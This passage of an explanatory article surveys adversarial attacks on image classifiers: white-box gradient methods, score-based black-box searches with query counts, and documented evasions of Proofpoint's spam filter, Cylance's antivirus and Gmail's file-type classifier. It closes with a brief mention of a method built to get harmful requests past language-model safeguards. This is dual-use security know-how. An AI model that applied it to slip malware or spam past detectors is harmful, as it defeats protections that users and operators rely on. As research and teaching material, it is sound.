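The last row shows where the linear approximation fails. FGSM almost never reached a chosen target, even though Carlini and Wagner let it try different step sizes. The iterative method used the same kind of gradient but succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time, because it recomputed the gradient as the picture changed. Units inside the network switch on and off along the way, which changes the sensitivities. Other classes' logits also move, and colour values can't go below black or above full brightness.

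Even so, the approximation can work well along the right path. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the target's logit rose almost in a straight line between the original picture and a successful adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9. But that path is hard to find from the gradient at the original picture alone. Given the figure of 0.0025, a small budget could therefore be enough, but success isn't guaranteed.

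### Are the residual probabilities the cause?

Setting an unlikely class's probability to zero would not stop these attacks, because the highest logit would still determine the label. For example, replacing softmax with sparsemax gives guacamole a probability of exactly zero for the cat photograph but leaves the logits unchanged. An altered picture that softmax would label "guacamole" therefore gets the same label from sparsemax, or from a classifier that returns no probabilities. A network trained with sparsemax from the beginning would learn different logits, so we can't infer its robustness from this argument.

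Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove that a classifier can be vulnerable even if its only outputs are 0 and 1. In the simplest case, each class's inputs are spread evenly over a ball of radius 1, and a flat boundary runs midway between the two centres. Suppose the space has 10,000 dimensions and the centres are 0.1 apart. The balls overlap heavily, but in so many dimensions almost all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat surface through its centre. Nearly every input is therefore on the correct side of the boundary, but only about 0.05 from it.

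Their bounds imply that this classifier mislabels fewer than 2 inputs in a million. Yet for all but about 2 inputs in a million, some change of length 0.1 produces a wrong label. A random change of the same length produces one at most about 3 times in 100,000. Sutton and colleagues saw a similar contrast in real networks trained to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart, where random changes ten times as long as a successful adversarial one mostly left the label unchanged.

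A classifier that outputs only 0 or 1 gives a gradient-based attack no gradient to follow, because small changes to the input usually leave the output unchanged. To explain how such an attack would work, Sutton and colleagues replaced the abrupt step with a smooth function. The smooth scores help an attacker find adversarial examples that would exist without them. Residual probabilities likewise guide the attacker by indicating where the input lies relative to the class boundaries. Making these probabilities smaller is not enough to prevent attacks. Carlini and Wagner's attacks also succeeded every time on networks that defensive distillation had made more confident.

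The ranking of the wrong classes is more useful in some attacks than in others. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest change that produces any wrong label, but aimed some runs at the nine most probable wrong classes. A selection procedure divided 12,000 passes through the network among the runs, giving more to those that improved the results most per pass. The aimed runs received 43 per cent of the passes when the size of a change was measured by the number of altered values, 39 per cent when it was measured by Euclidean distance, and less than 1 per cent when it was measured by the largest change to any one value, as in FGSM.

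These shares don't show that likely classes make better targets than unlikely ones. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes, so the aimed runs covered all of them, and the procedure could not give a less probable class more passes than a more probable one.

### Explanations of the underlying weakness

If residual probabilities don't cause the weakness, something else must make such small changes move the logits so far. Researchers don't agree on what that is, as Gorton and Lewis (2025) note in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*.

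Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to linearity. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, but in a nearly linear network many small changes to the input add up. The success of FGSM, a one-step attack that assumes linearity, supports this view. So does a test on a radial basis function network, which is much less linear and responds strongly only to inputs close to stored examples. FGSM still made it mislabel 55.4 per cent of MNIST digits, but the network had low confidence in its wrong answers. Such networks also generalise poorly to new pictures. Stevinson and colleagues object that linearity explains why gradient-based attacks work, but not why a network is more sensitive in some directions than in others.

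Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that networks learn *non-robust features*, patterns that help predict the correct label but that a small perturbation can reverse. To test this, researchers perturb each training picture towards a wrong class and relabel it as that class, so a picture that looks like a cat might now have the label "dog". They train a new network on these pictures and test it on ordinary ones with correct labels. If the new network does better than chance, it must have learned patterns from the perturbations that help predict the correct labels.

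*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and confirmed that networks can learn from non-robust features alone, even when the images appear to show a different class. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extended the finding to five collections of medical images.

However, non-robust features don't seem to be the whole explanation. The CIFAR-10 study also trained a network in the ordinary way on pictures processed to keep only robust features. Under attack with a budget of 8/255, this network was right 2.0 per cent of the time, compared with 61.6 per cent for a network trained on adversarial examples.

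A newer explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one partly activates others. For example, ResNet-18 computes 1,000 ImageNet logits from 512 numbers. An attacker can combine many small overlaps into one large effect. Stevinson and colleagues used these overlaps to derive the best perturbation for small linear networks. PGD found almost the same one, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the network had enough dimensions to keep the classes separate, 1,000 attack attempts produced no adversarial examples.

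The evidence is weaker for realistic image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 network a narrow layer just before the logits. With 2 dimensions in that layer, the overlaps between classes correlated at 0.89 with the attacks' side effects on other classes, but the network classified only 58.7 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. With 10 dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent and the correlation fell to 0.16. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could be the main cause of vulnerability, though they could control it directly only in toy models. In ResNet-18 they estimated superposition indirectly and found signs that training against attacks reduces it.

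These accounts may be compatible. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones that a perturbation could easily erase. After training on a mix of clean and adversarial examples, the network had dropped exactly the 70 weak features, which left fewer to overlap. This result is partly due to the design, because the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones. The network also reconstructed its inputs rather than classifying them.

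### How robust are the best classifiers now?

An ordinary network has almost no resistance to a white-box attack. The one in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* labelled 94.1 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but less than 4 per cent under a PGD attack. The most robust networks, which are trained on adversarial examples, do much better.

The usual benchmark for them is RobustBench, which runs a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test pictures that a classifier still labels correctly after the attacks. The table shows the most robust models for three collections of pictures, as reported in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The last column gives the accuracy of the best classifiers without such training.

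| Pictures | Budget | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Best ordinary classifier, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The most robust model on the benchmark labels about 79 of 100 ImageNet pictures correctly before the attack and 62 after it. Part of the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models comes from their designs. When Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet models with ordinary ones of the same design, the average gap was 8.5 percentage points. The newest model on the benchmark dates from 2024, so the results may not reflect later progress.

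Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, because a stronger attack could lower it. In tests that limited the largest change to any input value, Scionis and colleagues' combined attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 models. The improvements were under one percentage point on their measure of how close an attack comes to the best known results, so AutoAttack's estimates seem reasonably tight for this kind of change.

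The choice of budget makes more difference to comparisons between models. When Scionis and colleagues varied it, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places in the ranking. The benchmark also counts any wrong label as a success for the attacker. An attacker who wanted one particular unlikely class would succeed on fewer pictures, but these figures don't show how many fewer.

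## How does an attacker do it with only the returned scores?

An attacker who sees only the scores has to search by trial and error. They make a small change to the picture, keep it if it raises the score they want or undo it if it doesn't, and then try another.

Suppose every change the attacker keeps raises guacamole's logit by 0.05 and leaves the other three the same. The first change raises guacamole's probability from 0.0000061 to 0.0000064. The gain is tiny, but the attacker only needs to know that the probability rose.

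| Changes kept | Guacamole's logit | Guacamole's probability | Cat's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0.0000061 | 0.9924 |
| 1 | −1.95 | 0.0000064 | 0.9924 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.9923 |
| 120 | 4 | 0.0025 | 0.9900 |
| 180 | 7 | 0.0471 | 0.9457 |
| 240 | 10 | 0.4981 | 0.4981 |

Guacamole's probability equals cat's after 240 steps and exceeds it on the next one. Most of the rise comes in the last quarter of the search, although every step adds the same amount to guacamole's logit. The attacker needs more than 240 queries, because testing changes that don't help also takes queries. In the early steps, the attacker relies on the smallest digits of the returned probabilities. If the service rounded to four decimal places, it would return 0.0000 for guacamole until the 43rd step, and the attacker couldn't tell which changes to keep.

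In an untargeted attack, the attacker can instead watch cat's probability and keep any change that lowers it. This raises the total of the residual probabilities, no matter which classes gain.

### Evolving images from scores

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used this kind of search in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) to make the fooling images that Zhou and Firestone later showed to people. They ran the networks on their own computers with no limit on queries, but their evolutionary program used only the class scores. The search didn't start from a photograph, so there was no original label to change and no perturbation budget.

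For every class, the program stored the image with the highest score so far. It then repeatedly picked a stored image, altered it at random and ran the result through the network. If the new image scored higher for any class than that class's stored image, it replaced the stored image. An alteration to the best "starfish" might therefore produce a new best "baseball". The program could use a rise in any score, including those of low-ranked classes.

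On a network trained on MNIST digits, every run took fewer than 50 generations to produce unrecognisable images that the network classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99 per cent confidence. AlexNet, with its 1,000 ImageNet classes, was harder to fool. When the program altered pixels independently, the median confidence across classes was 21.59 per cent after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes reached 99 per cent or more. The median reached 88.11 per cent after 5,000 generations when the program instead evolved small networks that calculate each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition.

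Even this version did poorly on cats and dogs, which make up many of ImageNet's classes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that softmax may be partly responsible. An image that raises the score for one breed of spaniel tends to raise the scores for other spaniels too, and they take a share of the probability. Alternatively, AlexNet may have learned cats and dogs more thoroughly because so many of its training images showed them. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

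The researchers also retrained the networks with an extra class for fooling images and ran the search again. For ImageNet, the median confidence fell from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. For MNIST, the search still reached 99.99 per cent confidence after 15 rounds of retraining.

### Estimating the gradient

Later attacks start from a real photograph, stay within a perturbation budget and try to use fewer queries. They fall into two families, gradient estimation and random search, as described in *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on a defence.

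The first family reconstructs the gradient from the replies and then uses it in an ordinary white-box attack such as PGD. The simplest way is *finite differences*. The attacker raises one colour value slightly, lowers it slightly, and compares the two scores:

∂F/∂xᵢ ≈ (F(x + h·eᵢ) − F(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here F is the score the attacker wants to raise, h is a small step, and eᵢ is a change to colour value i alone. Estimating the gradient this way takes two queries per colour value. Inception v3 accepts pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, which have 268,203 colour values, so one gradient takes 536,406 queries. PGD uses a new gradient at every step.

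Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, reduced the cost with *natural evolution strategies* (NES). Despite the name, this method has no population that survives from one round to the next. The attacker changes all the colour values at once with a pattern of random noise u, submits the picture with the pattern added and with it subtracted, and repeats this for n patterns:

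gradient ≈ (1 / 2nσ) × Σ (F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)) · uᵢ

The number σ (sigma) sets the strength of the noise. If adding a pattern raises guacamole's score and subtracting it lowers the score, the pattern counts positively in the sum. If the effects are reversed, it counts negatively. A pattern that doesn't change the score adds nothing to the sum.

Ilyas and colleagues used 50 noisy copies of the picture for each gradient estimate, made by adding and subtracting 25 random noise patterns. The picture has 268,203 colour values, so 25 random directions capture, on average, only about 1 per cent of the gradient's length. But a step based on such a rough estimate still makes some progress on average, and at 50 queries per step the attacker can take hundreds of steps.

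The attack then takes PGD steps using only the sign of each entry in the gradient estimate, so guacamole's tiny probability is less of an obstacle than in some white-box attacks. The returned scores must still have enough digits to differ between two noisy copies.

A later method called *Bandits* carries information over from one estimate to the next, so that each step doesn't have to start afresh.

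### Random search

The second family of attacks works without the gradient and keeps any change that helps. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, which takes fewer than 20 lines of code. The attacker randomly draws a direction, such as "more red in this pixel", from a fixed list and tries a small step that way. If the correct class's probability falls, the attacker keeps the step. Otherwise the attacker tries the opposite step, and if that doesn't help either, moves on to another direction.

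Each direction takes only 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average, because the first sign the attacker tries often works. The directions are all perpendicular and the attacker never uses one twice, so no step undoes an earlier one. Using perpendicular directions also keeps the total change small. After T steps of length s, its Euclidean length is s√T, so 400 steps of 0.2 produce a change of length 4, compared with 80 if they all went the same way.

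The choice of directions affects how often a try succeeds. Guo, Gardner and colleagues tested random directions on a ResNet-50 network. When each direction changed a single colour value, either adding or subtracting it lowered the correct class's probability 73 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent when each direction was a smooth wave across the whole picture. With the waves, the median untargeted attack took 582 queries instead of 944. But the waves failed on slightly more pictures, because some pictures seem to need finer changes.

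In attacks on ResNet-50 with randomly chosen target classes, SimBA succeeded every time and used 7,899 queries on average. The NES attack, which estimates gradients, succeeded 98.7 per cent of the time and used an average of 20,614. SimBA also made smaller changes to the images on average.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) begins by covering the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers every colour by the full perturbation budget. The attacker then picks a square at a random position and again shifts each of its colours up or down by the full budget, keeping the change if it reduces the margin between the correct class and the runner-up. For a picture 224 pixels wide, the squares start at about 50 pixels on a side and shrink to about 3 over 10,000 queries.

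With a budget of 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps out of 255, Square Attack changed the label of every correctly classified test picture on ResNet-50. It needed 73 queries on average, with a median of 11. On VGG-16, the median was 1, so the opening stripes were enough for at least half of the pictures.

Much of this efficiency comes from changing pixels in solid squares. When Andriushchenko and colleagues instead changed the same number of pixels at scattered positions, with a separate random sign for each colour value, the average number of queries rose from 73 to 401. They explain that the first layer of a convolutional network processes small square patches, so a solid square can shift its outputs more than scattered pixels can.

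These 73 queries aren't comparable with SimBA's totals, because the two attacks limited the size of the change in different ways. When both were tested on ResNet-50 with the same limit on the change's Euclidean length, Square Attack failed on 0.7 per cent of pictures and SimBA on 12.7 per cent. On the pictures where these two attacks and a third all succeeded, Square Attack averaged 287 queries and SimBA 563.

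Random search can beat an attack that has the true gradient when the network's gradients near the input are close to zero or point in unhelpful directions, a problem researchers call *gradient masking*. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested an MNIST network of this kind with a Euclidean budget of 2.5. It still classified 36.0 per cent of the digits correctly after 100 restarts of PGD, a gradient-based attack, but only 2.4 per cent after one run of Square Attack. Square Attack compares scores at points some distance apart, so it can succeed where the local slope is misleading.

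### What each part of the reply was worth

Ilyas and colleagues also measured how much harder the attack becomes as the service returns less information. They attacked an Inception v3 network with 78 per cent accuracy, gave each picture a random target class, and allowed changes of up to 0.05 per colour value. The last column is based on the 2019 price of Google's vision service, which Guo, Gardner and colleagues report as $1.50 per 1,000 images.

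| What the attacker sees | Pictures | Success | Median queries | Cost at $1.50 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 probabilities | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 | about $17 |
| Top label and its score | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 | about $74 |
| Top label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million | about $4,050 |

When all the residual probabilities were hidden and only the predicted class's score was returned, the attack needed about four times as many queries. Hiding that score too increased the number of queries about another 54 times. In these experiments, the predicted class's score therefore helped the attacker much more than the other 999 probabilities did.

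This is surprising at first, because an attacker who sees only "cat, 0.9924" has no reading for guacamole at all. The solution is to start at the other end, with a photograph of guacamole. The service labels it "guacamole" and returns a score for that label. The attacker then makes the picture look more and more like the cat photograph without losing the label, by alternating between two moves:

1. Bring every colour value closer to its value in the cat photograph, as far as possible while "guacamole" remains in the reply.
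2. Use NES to raise guacamole's score without moving farther from the cat photograph.

The second move gives guacamole enough of a lead to remain the top label when the first move is repeated. At the end, the picture is within the perturbation budget of the cat photograph, and the service still classifies it as guacamole. When the service returns only the top label, guacamole is the predicted class throughout the attack, so its probability is never a residual probability.

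When the service returns only a label, the attacker has to build a substitute for the score. Ilyas and colleagues submitted 50 copies of the picture, each with slight random noise, and counted how many kept the target label. If 45 copies keep it, the picture is probably farther inside the target's region than if 30 do. Each substitute score takes 50 queries instead of one, which by itself would explain most of the 54-fold increase.

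The ratios in the table describe only three attacks from 2018, and the label-only result comes from just 100 pictures. Later label-only attacks need far fewer queries. Still, Javeri and colleagues describe attacks that use scores as generally stronger than label-only attacks and harder to defend against.

Ilyas and colleagues tried the method for limited replies on a commercial service, Google Cloud Vision. The service returned a varying number of labels for each picture, up to ten, and there was no public list of all its labels. Its scores didn't sum to one and seemed to be neither probabilities nor logits. For a photograph of skiers, the service returned labels including "skiing" and "ski" but not "dog". Starting from a photograph of a dog, the researchers produced a picture that looked like the skiers but that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91 per cent.

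The budget for this picture was 0.1 per colour value, twice the budget in the main experiments. This single example shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it would have worked. Guo, Gardner and colleagues later reported a success rate on the same service for the easier goal of removing the top three labels from the reply. SimBA did this for about 70 per cent of 50 pictures within 5,000 queries, or $7.50, per picture. A label-only attack succeeded on 25 per cent with the same number of queries.

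### Does it matter which wrong class is ahead?

The results so far show that scores help an attacker, but they don't show whether the order of the wrong classes helps. SimBA's usual untargeted version doesn't use that order. It lowers the probability of the correct class, regardless of how the lost probability is distributed among the other classes.

Lowering the original class's probability can waste effort when there are many classes. If there are only four labels, cat can't remain the prediction once its probability is below 0.25, but with 1,000 labels it could fall to 0.05 and still be the prediction if no other class had more than 0.04. To change the prediction, the attacker needs the freed probability to collect in one other class.

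Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, tested a simple remedy. The attack runs as usual for a few iterations, then fixes the leading wrong class as its target. They compared this with the ordinary attack on 100 ImageNet pictures, with a budget of 8 brightness steps. As an upper reference, they also ran the attack towards the class the ordinary attack had ended up at, which no real attacker would know in advance. The Square Attack runs used cross-entropy instead of the usual margin loss.

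| Network and attack | Ordinary | Steered towards the leading wrong class | Steered towards the class known afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, SimBA | 43% | 70% | 70% |
| ResNet-50, Square Attack | 81% | 94% | 95% |
| ViT-B/16, SimBA | 46% | 52% | 51% |
| ResNet-18, SimBA | 85% | 90% | 93% |
| VGG-16, SimBA | 84% | 85% | 89% |
| AlexNet, SimBA | 77% | 78% | 78% |

ResNet-50 had the largest gain of the five networks, but across all five, SimBA's success rate rose from 67 to 75 per cent. Repeating the ResNet-50 test with five different random seeds also showed a clear benefit, so the gain on that network is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run.

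Targeting a wrong class chosen at random cut SimBA's success rate on ResNet-50 to 14 per cent and Square Attack's to 53 per cent. A fixed target therefore helps the attacker only if it is a suitable one.

The figures of 43 and 70 per cent come from runs of up to 10,000 iterations. SimBA makes 1.4 to 1.5 queries per iteration, so the limit was around 14,000 to 15,000 queries. Tariolle and Yger compare the 14 per cent with the 43 per cent but don't give the limit for the random-target runs. Some of their other side experiments allowed 15,000 iterations. If the random-target runs did too, random targets did even worse than the comparison implies, because they had more iterations.

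The useful information was already in the reply for the unaltered photograph. With SimBA, the class that the method settled on was always the original runner-up. Targeting the runner-up from the very first step succeeded 79 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent with a few exploratory steps. (Both figures are above the 70 per cent in the table, so these runs evidently had different settings.)

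For the cat photograph, the finding suggests that an attacker who wants any wrong label should aim for dog rather than guacamole. The evidence is weaker for the rest of the list, because nobody compared the third-ranked class with the thirtieth. The attack also didn't need the ideal target. SimBA and Square Attack did almost as well as if they had known which class the ordinary attack would reach, although they settled on that class in only about 35 to 75 per cent of runs, depending on the network.

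Steering made no difference when the attack already tracked the runner-up class, as Square Attack does at every step with its usual margin loss. With that loss and up to 15,000 queries, Square Attack succeeded on 98.7 per cent of pictures with or without steering. With cross-entropy, it succeeded on 85.0 per cent without steering and 98.0 per cent with it. Steering also failed to help Bandits, whose success rate across the five networks fell from 37 to 34 per cent. Tariolle and Yger argue that estimating a gradient already gives an attack enough direction.

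They also overstate the difference between steering and the margin loss when they argue that steering has its own use because the margin loss needs logits and some services return only probabilities. An attacker who receives both softmax probabilities, with enough digits, can use the margin loss directly, because the difference between their logarithms equals the difference between the two logits. For cat and dog, ln 0.9924 − ln 0.0067 is 5.0, the margin from the first example.

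Steering also had no detectable effect on two networks trained to resist attacks. SimBA succeeded on 22 to 28 per cent of pictures and Square Attack on 56 to 70 per cent, whichever version the researchers used. Most attacks either succeeded within 100 iterations or had still failed at the end, so steering could have made a difference for only a few pictures. The test used only 50 pictures, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

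### Score-based attacks in late 2026

Square Attack already fooled undefended networks almost every time in 2019, so newer work mostly looks for other ways to change a picture. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a *diffusion model*, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in small steps. The attack turns the original picture partly back into noise, then has the generator restore it in five steps. Before the first step and after each one, the attack uses up to 120 queries to push the generator's internal version of the picture towards a wrong label.

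Every version of the attack raises the log-probability of the runner-up, the wrong class with the highest probability at that moment. A stronger version also has the generator draw a little of the runner-up class, which takes one extra query per step. The table shows the share of 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the classifiers still labelled correctly after the attack, averaged over eleven classifiers. Before the attack, the average was 89.4 per cent.

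| Search method inside the generator | Accuracy left after up to 720 queries | Accuracy left when the generator also draws the runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| ZOsignSGD (gradient estimation) | 12.1% | 6.1% |
| NES | 12.6% | 7.0% |
| Bandits | 16.7% | 8.9% |
| Square Attack | 24.1% | 14.7% |
| SimBA | 70.8% | 55.5% |

Random search does worse than gradient estimation here, although it did better in the earlier results on pixels. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the size of each trial change. The best methods alter the generator's whole internal representation with every query, whereas SimBA alters one number at a time and has only 720 queries.

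Using a generator to draw the runner-up class helps every method, including Bandits, which gained nothing from Tariolle and Yger's steering. Steering only selects which score the attack follows, while the generator also adds information about what the runner-up class looks like. That information does little by itself, since the generator left a ResNet-50 network with 85.2 per cent accuracy when used without the score-based nudges.

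The generator can also add visible features of the runner-up class, which makes the new label less clearly a mistake, and the pictures became less like real photographs by a standard measure of image quality. The attack sets no limit on how far any pixel may change, so its 720 queries can't be compared with Square Attack's 73.

The same freedom may explain why the attack worked on four networks trained on adversarial examples, cutting their average accuracy from 83.2 to 9.6 per cent. Such training usually prepares a network for small changes to pixels, not for pictures that a generator has redrawn.

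Chen and colleagues also compared score-based and label-only attacks on ResNet-50. The score-based attack reduced accuracy to 10.3 per cent after 720 queries, while a label-only attack using the same generator left it at 39.4 per cent after 720 queries and 45.2 per cent after 7,200. The extra queries made the label-only attack less effective because they moved the images closer to the originals, and so closer to the class boundary. Saving them as ordinary image files rounds the colours, which returned many of them to the correct label. Part of the gap therefore comes from rounding, and a label-only attack that stopped farther from the boundary might do better.

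Another approach is to learn more from each reply. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) trains two helper networks during the attack, one to propose changes and one to evaluate them. For every query to the classifier, it updates the proposing network 120 times and the evaluating network 40 times, so the attacker does more computing locally but needs fewer queries.

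*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) instead uses visible changes. The attack paints short coloured lines on the picture, like scratches, until they cover about 2 per cent of it. For each line, the attacker tries 25 random positions, angles and colours and keeps the best. Once the lines reach this coverage, the attacker goes back over them one at a time and replaces any that a new line can improve on.

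On ResNet-50, this changed the label of 98.4 per cent of 500 pictures within 10,000 queries, using 796 on average. An earlier attack called IMPACT, which evolves irregular patches, succeeded on 95.8 per cent with an average of 839 queries when rerun on the same pictures and hardware. Computing time differed more, with the lines taking 0.22 seconds per picture and IMPACT taking 22.53 seconds. The 2 per cent is an average over a batch of pictures, so the lines may have covered more of some pictures.

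Reaching a chosen wrong label was much harder. With random targets and the same limits, Gupta and colleagues succeeded on 43.0 per cent of pictures for ResNet-50, 70.8 per cent for ViT-B/16 and 80.0 per cent for VGG-16. IMPACT's own paper reports 57.8 per cent for ResNet-50, though not on a matched set of pictures. Even an attacker who sees every probability can still fail to get one particular wrong label on a large share of pictures when only a small part of each may change.

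## Have such attacks evaded filters and detectors in use?

Most of the attacks described so far changed the labels that classifiers gave to photographs in laboratory tests. Spam filters, malware scanners and detectors of banned images are also classifiers, and an attack evades them if it gets such material past them. Researchers have evaded several products in use, sometimes with the help of scores that the products exposed. The documented cases involving criminals mostly involve cruder methods, such as cropping a logo or wearing a wig.

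### Two classes and a threshold

The simplest malware scanner has two classes, malicious and harmless. When it flags a file, the only residual probability is the one for "harmless", and the attacker tries to raise it. Because there is only one wrong label, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. The two probabilities sum to one, so anyone who sees the score for "malicious" can calculate the probability of "harmless".

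If a file's logit for "malicious" is 6 higher than its logit for "harmless", softmax gives "harmless" a probability of 0.0025. How far the attacker has to raise that probability depends on the rule the operator applies to the scores.

| Operator's rule | Probability of "harmless" the attacker needs | Logit units to make up |
|---|---|---|
| Block only if "malicious" is at least 0.9 | just over 0.1 | 3.8 |
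| Block if "malicious" is the likelier class | just over 0.5 | 6.0 |
| Let through only if "harmless" is at least 0.9, and have a person check or block the rest | 0.9 | 8.2 |

An operator might choose the first rule to avoid losing legitimate files, but it makes the attacker's task easier, because a file can get through even when the scanner assigns it an almost 90 per cent probability of being malicious. Under the third rule, an attack that stops as soon as the label changes would send the file to a human analyst, so the attacker has to lower the score further or fool the analyst as well.

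### Files that still have to work

A perturbation budget makes little sense for malware, because nobody judges a file by looking at its bytes. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that a file with 1,000 altered bytes is still malware if it still does harm. They nonetheless count altered bytes to measure how difficult an attack is.

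An attacker who modifies a program to evade a detector has to keep it working. Shifting every byte would almost certainly break it, whereas a photograph remains valid when every colour shifts by a few brightness steps. Spam has a similar constraint, since the recipient must still be able to read the offer.

Attackers face a further difficulty, according to NIST, because many security classifiers judge features extracted from a file, such as its size. An attacker may be able to calculate which feature values would look harmless, but must then build a file that has those values and still runs. Methods designed for images often produce combinations of feature values that no working file or network connection could have.

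An attacker can get around this by leaving the malicious part unchanged and adding harmless material. Researchers had shown by 2004 that altered messages could fool the simple linear classifiers then used in spam filters.

### Proofpoint's email filter

Proofpoint's email filter wrote details of its spam scores into message headers, the technical lines that most readers never see, so that customers could check how it had rated a message. Outsiders could also receive these headers, because some customers' mail servers included them in automatic replies to undeliverable messages.

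In 2019, researchers collected these scores and used them to train a copy of the scoring model, a process that resembles knowledge distillation. PromptRiskDB's case summary, *ProofPoint Evasion*, identifies them as working at the firm Silent Break Security. They studied the copy and learned how to write messages that the real filter would score more favourably. NIST calls this a *transfer* attack, because the attacker develops it on a substitute model and then uses it on the real one.

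The National Vulnerability Database's official record, *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), says that an attacker could use the copy to obtain "preferable scores", with the goal of delivering malicious emails. PromptRiskDB says that the researchers did bypass the live system.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes how much this mattered. According to the company, the copied score was an interim value that the product did not use directly to block spam, and the engine that produced it played no part in detecting malware. Most customers also used a newer engine that updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, which would make a copy much less useful. Proofpoint rated the severity at 3.7 out of 10. It advised customers to change a setting to prevent the automatic replies and said they could also remove the scores from the headers.

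Proofpoint had an interest in playing the finding down, but a better score does not guarantee that a message is delivered. Neither the database entry nor the company's response includes the number of messages that got through. The case is good evidence that exposed scores can be enough to copy part of a commercial filter, but weaker evidence that the copy would have defeated the whole product. NIST reports that the research did not lead to attacks by criminals.

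### Cylance's malware scanner

In 2019, two researchers at the Australian firm Skylight Cyber bought a copy of an antivirus product from Cylance, which BlackBerry had recently acquired. The product relied heavily on a neural network and gave each file a single score, which BlackBerry (2017) describes as running from −1 to 1, with negative scores for malicious files. The researchers reverse-engineered the product and studied how it computed the score, which they could also read in a log file.

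Researchers found that a malware detection model gave too much weight to features of certain legitimate programs. When they added text from one of these programs, a game, to known malware, the model usually classified the result as harmless. The malicious code did not change, so the files still worked.

Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) reports the antivirus's scores before and after the attack, on a scale from −1,000 to 1,000. WannaCry, which disrupted hospitals in 2017, went from −1,000 to 545, and the hacking tool Mimikatz went from −799 to 998. Across a larger sample, the average rose from −0.92 to 0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1. About 84 per cent of the files passed as benign. Some of the others were still labelled "malicious" but had very different scores, a partial success that an attacker who saw only the label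 would have missed.

Skylight Cyber's own summary in the AI Incident Database puts the attack's success rate at close to 90 per cent of 384 files, while Cylance's internal tests found a rate of 50 per cent. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports both the company's figure and a rate of about 85 per cent from the researchers, and concludes that finding a successful bypass would take little effort at either rate.

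BlackBerry (2019) replied within three days of the disclosure that the technique was "not a universal bypass". It added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. BlackBerry asked a testing firm, SE Labs, to check the fix. In September, BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported that SE Labs had tried the original technique and others, and that the updated product had detected every altered file. BlackBerry did not say how many files SE Labs had tested.

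The CERT Coordination Center was less confident. It expected the patch to stop the specific text the researchers had used, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" still allowed tampering. It based this on the network's similarity to image classifiers that researchers had already fooled, but acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether file structure makes such attacks harder.

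NIST lists this case, too, as a demonstration that did not lead to attacks in the wild. The case also provides little evidence about how well a score-based search would work on such a product, because the researchers found the weakness by examining the software and used the scores to confirm that the trick worked.

### Gmail's file sorter

Nasr and colleagues, most of them at Google, used gradients to attack the system that scans Gmail attachments. Gmail runs quick checks on each attachment, then sends it to scanners that specialise in particular file types. A neural network called Magika helps identify the type by giving a probability to each type on its list. An attacker only needs to make a wrong type more probable than the right one, because the file may then go to a scanner that is poor at recognising that kind of malware.

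Google had published Magika with the same parameters that Gmail was using, which made a white-box attack possible. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90 per cent of cases. The researchers adapted a method developed to find text that gets harmful requests past the safeguards of language models.

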